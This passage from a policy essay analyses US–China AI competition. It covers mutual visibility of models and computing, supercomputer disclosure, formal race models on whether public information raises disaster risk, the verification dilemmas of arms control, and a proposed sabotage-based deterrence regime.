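|---|---|---|---|
| What can American models on sale do? | Good | Very good | Good |
| What can unreleased American models do? | Poor | Good, if companies cooperate | Poor, unless its spies succeed |
| What can downloadable Chinese models do? | Good | Very good | Very good |
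| How much computing does America have? | Good | Good | Good |
| How much computing does China have? | Poor | Fair | Good |

China can therefore see more of its rival's chips and buildings, while the United States can see more of its rival's models. An American analyst can examine the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a Chinese analyst can only send questions to Claude, probably through an account in someone else's name. Since methods can matter more than chips, the American advantage may be worth more than AI Frontiers suggests. It would disappear if Chinese hackers stole an American model's weights, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

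Chinese intelligence agencies don't publish their estimates of American AI, but Chinese readers could learn about Anthropic's unreleased models from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post. The leaked DeepSeek transcript put the company much further behind than CAISI's tests did, so the two governments could easily disagree about the size of the gap.

### Does the evidence keep coming?

Public evidence is less useful if a state can withdraw it when it starts to matter, as China did with supercomputers. The Top500 project ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year, using a standard calculation called Linpack. Owners run the calculation and submit the result, so a country can keep a machine off the list by not submitting one.

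China's Sunway TaihuLight once led the Top500 list of supercomputers with 93 quadrillion calculations a second. China then completed prototypes of three exascale machines, which can do at least a quintillion calculations a second, but disclosed too little about them for them to be ranked, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. A Chinese scientist told the newspaper that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, speculated to the journalist Ling that holding first place might provoke Washington into restricting more technology. China's own list of its top 100 machines also left out the exascale systems (insideHPC, 2025).

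The withdrawal did not hide the machines' existence from Dongarra, who thought all three might already be running. But outsiders lost a reliable measure of the machines' speed. They would lose the same kind of evidence if AI companies stopped submitting models for testing.

In June 2026 China partly reversed course. A machine in Shenzhen called LineShine, which had never been on the list, entered at number one with 2.198 exaflops, or quintillion calculations a second (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). It kept first place in November, when the list had 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But Fortune (2026) counted only five publicly verified exascale computers in the world, and LineShine was the only Chinese one. The older machines are still missing, so the number of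 Chinese entries is a poor guide to what China has built. (Linpack is also a poor guide to AI capacity, because it uses much more precise arithmetic than AI training needs.)

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) offers a theory of choices like showing LineShine and hiding the others. It covers "clandestine" capabilities, such as codebreaking, which may stop working once a rival learns of them. Under the theory, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways to do the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

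Long illustrated this with submarines in a 2021 podcast from the journal International Security. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this ability secret because it had no substitute for it and expected the Soviets to catch up. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets responded with longer-range missiles that let their submarines stay near home. By the 1980s the Navy could track them again and believed the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter boats. This time its leaders talked about the capability in Congress, hoping to persuade Moscow that it could not compete.

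LineShine seems to fit the theory. It runs entirely on conventional processors, whereas most machines of its kind also use graphics chips, which American export controls target. Publicity would therefore do China little harm and would suggest that the controls have failed, though this is only a guess at China's motives.

The theory predicts that states will be fairly open about how many AI chips they have, because a rival that knows the number can't do much about it. It also predicts that they will hide any flaw their models have found in a rival's software, because the rival could fix it with one update. Training methods are a harder case because a rival would copy a better method rather than counter it, which gives the owner an even stronger reason for secrecy than the Navy had.

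Developers can also hide a method while showing what it achieves. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends this for weapons, and AI companies already do it when they publish a model's scores but not how they built it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the American stealth aircraft program as an apparent success of this kind. The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false technical details.

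What states choose to show can also mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, but the American ships had better missiles inside the hull. A country that shows off giant data centers could also look stronger than it is.

China and the United States have already become more secretive about AI. China restricts its researchers' travel, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model. American companies publish fewer of their methods, and in November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. But most of the secrecy inside companies has commercial causes, and Moonshot published the weights of its best model that month. The supercomputer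 case shows that openness can end quickly and then partly return.

### Can knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

Even if states keep a good view of each other, they won't necessarily be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which better information often raises the risk of disaster.

Each team in the model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

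Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability (s = c/2), so weaker teams take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise a rival that dropped all precautions would overtake it.

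| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Public information calms the race when one team is far ahead and makes it much worse when the teams are close. On these numbers, the harm outweighs the benefit on average. The result can reverse when teams are less hostile (lower e) and cutting corners counts for more than capability (lower µ). With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% if each team knows only its own strength.

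The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. There, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners barely raises a team's chance of winning, so even two teams that know they are close stay careful.

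In their main example, public information makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The difference can be small even in a very decisive race. When the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases, using the values from that example.

In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish their results and still spend significantly on safety, which the older model would not predict. They tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

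Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers know what they would gain from more resources. Training a larger version of today's models fits that description better than searching for a new method does. If the last stage before superintelligence turned out to be decisive, tests showing that China was only a few months behind would be dangerous information.

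The models also leave out some of what governments fear, because the disaster in them is an accident rather than a war. They also define "public" to mean that both sides know the truth and know that the other side knows it. American and Chinese estimates of the gap don't agree well enough to meet that definition. A visible gap also doesn't always calm the weaker side. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard holds back from using the technology until it catches up, but only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

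### What states do when they cannot see

A state that knows little about its rival may plan for the worst. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to promote an American atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in the missile race. Khrushchev apparently hoped that exaggerating the Soviet arsenal would make the United States give up, but the Americans built faster. By the researchers' figures, the United States had 40 long-range missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had 4.

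The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. It built most of them after its satellites had shown that the Soviet arsenal was tiny, so ignorance explains the start of the build-up better than its eventual size. Better information may come too late to stop a build-up once factories have orders and generals have plans.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples of knowledge starting a race and secrecy preventing one. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite program a low priority, then sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were, did not respond with programs of their own. Because the researchers chose examples that fit their theory, the examples illustrate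 it but don't test it.

DeepSeek's R1 model was more like Sputnik than the missile gap, because its quality was real and anyone could check it. Better monitoring would have made R1 less of a surprise in Washington, but it would not have changed the fact that a Chinese company was close behind. Early warning could still have helped officials avoid a panicked response.

### When monitoring is also spying

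An agreement to slow a race requires each side to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this requirement often prevents a deal, because monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that it gives the other side a military advantage. Suppose one state insists on an 80% chance of detecting a violation, but its rival can safely open up only enough to allow 50%. Then no deal is possible, even if both would be better off with one and neither intends to cheat.

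Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 and had no such weapons by the 2003 invasion. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept the inspectors from reassuring anyone, which contributed to the war.

States can avoid the problem by limiting only what they can watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the great powers between the world wars managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Satellites and chip records could support a similar limit for AI, for instance on the size of new data centers. A limit on what developers do inside those data centers would need inspections.

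How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to cause less trouble in a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, where rivals already know a lot, than in one where the government conceals its affairs. By that reasoning, America should find it easier than China to admit inspectors, unless its data centers also do secret government work.

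Daley argues that better technology can make agreement harder. If a deal required both countries to declare every training run above a certain size, monitors might check the declarations by collecting reports on how hard the chips are working. Those reports could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its hardware is and how fast the country could mobilize its computing in a crisis. The inspected country must also worry about what its rival's future AI could extract from the stored data, so it discloses less, which leaves doubts. Opponents of the agreement cite those doubts to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

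Daley's historical example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban needed visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

The argument applies mainly to monitoring that needs the rival's cooperation. A better satellite needs no permission, and in Coe and Vaynman's theory it makes simple agreements easier by catching more cheating without inspections. Daley's cycle is also not inevitable. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they judged that these would reveal few secrets. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval inside a country can make rivals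 willing to risk agreements with intensive checks.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to verify what information left the building. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in a few small tasks. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

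### Sabotage on imperfect information

Misjudging a rival would do the most immediate harm if states had promised to act on what they saw. Under the sabotage plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance first with covert tampering and then, if necessary, with missile strikes.

Suppose sabotage always works, and that missing a real bid would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A state should then attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10%. In the imaginary search for covert projects described earlier, an alarm raised suspicion from 1% to 14%. A state using this rule would attack, and would be wrong six times out of seven.

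If the stakes were more extreme, the same evidence might not prevent an attack. If missing a real bid were 99 times as bad as attacking over a false alarm, the threshold for attacking would fall to 1%. A state that began with a 10% suspicion would still be 2.3% suspicious after that search found nothing, so it would attack anyway. AI Frontiers calls the consequences of a missed warning existential and warns that each side might attack early because it expected the other to do so.

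Missed warnings weaken deterrence as well. If a rival has an 80% chance of finding a secret project in time, the project is a good gamble only if the prize is more than four times the loss from being caught. Many leaders might think superintelligence meets that condition.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They want governments to agree on which actions are more serious than others, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put data centers far from cities and prefer cyberattacks to missiles. They also argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help those states avoid disrupting ordinary AI services. In the longer run, AI inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

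Hendrycks and Khoja later replied, fairly, that poor visibility would trouble any race to superintelligence. But a government that misreads its rival under this plan may attack, whereas in an ordinary race it would probably spend more money. Milder forms of sabotage reduce the damage from a mistake, but they also make it easier to order an attack on weak evidence. Coe and Vaynman's problem is acute for inspections, because a state would be showing its cooling systems, power supply and software to the people most likely to sabotage them. AI inspectors that report only a verdict could solve this, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers doubts that the tools will exist in time.

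Covert sabotage would also create a new kind of false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives a saboteur cover. For the same reason, a laboratory could suspect a foreign attack when a training run fails by accident, and its government might retaliate.
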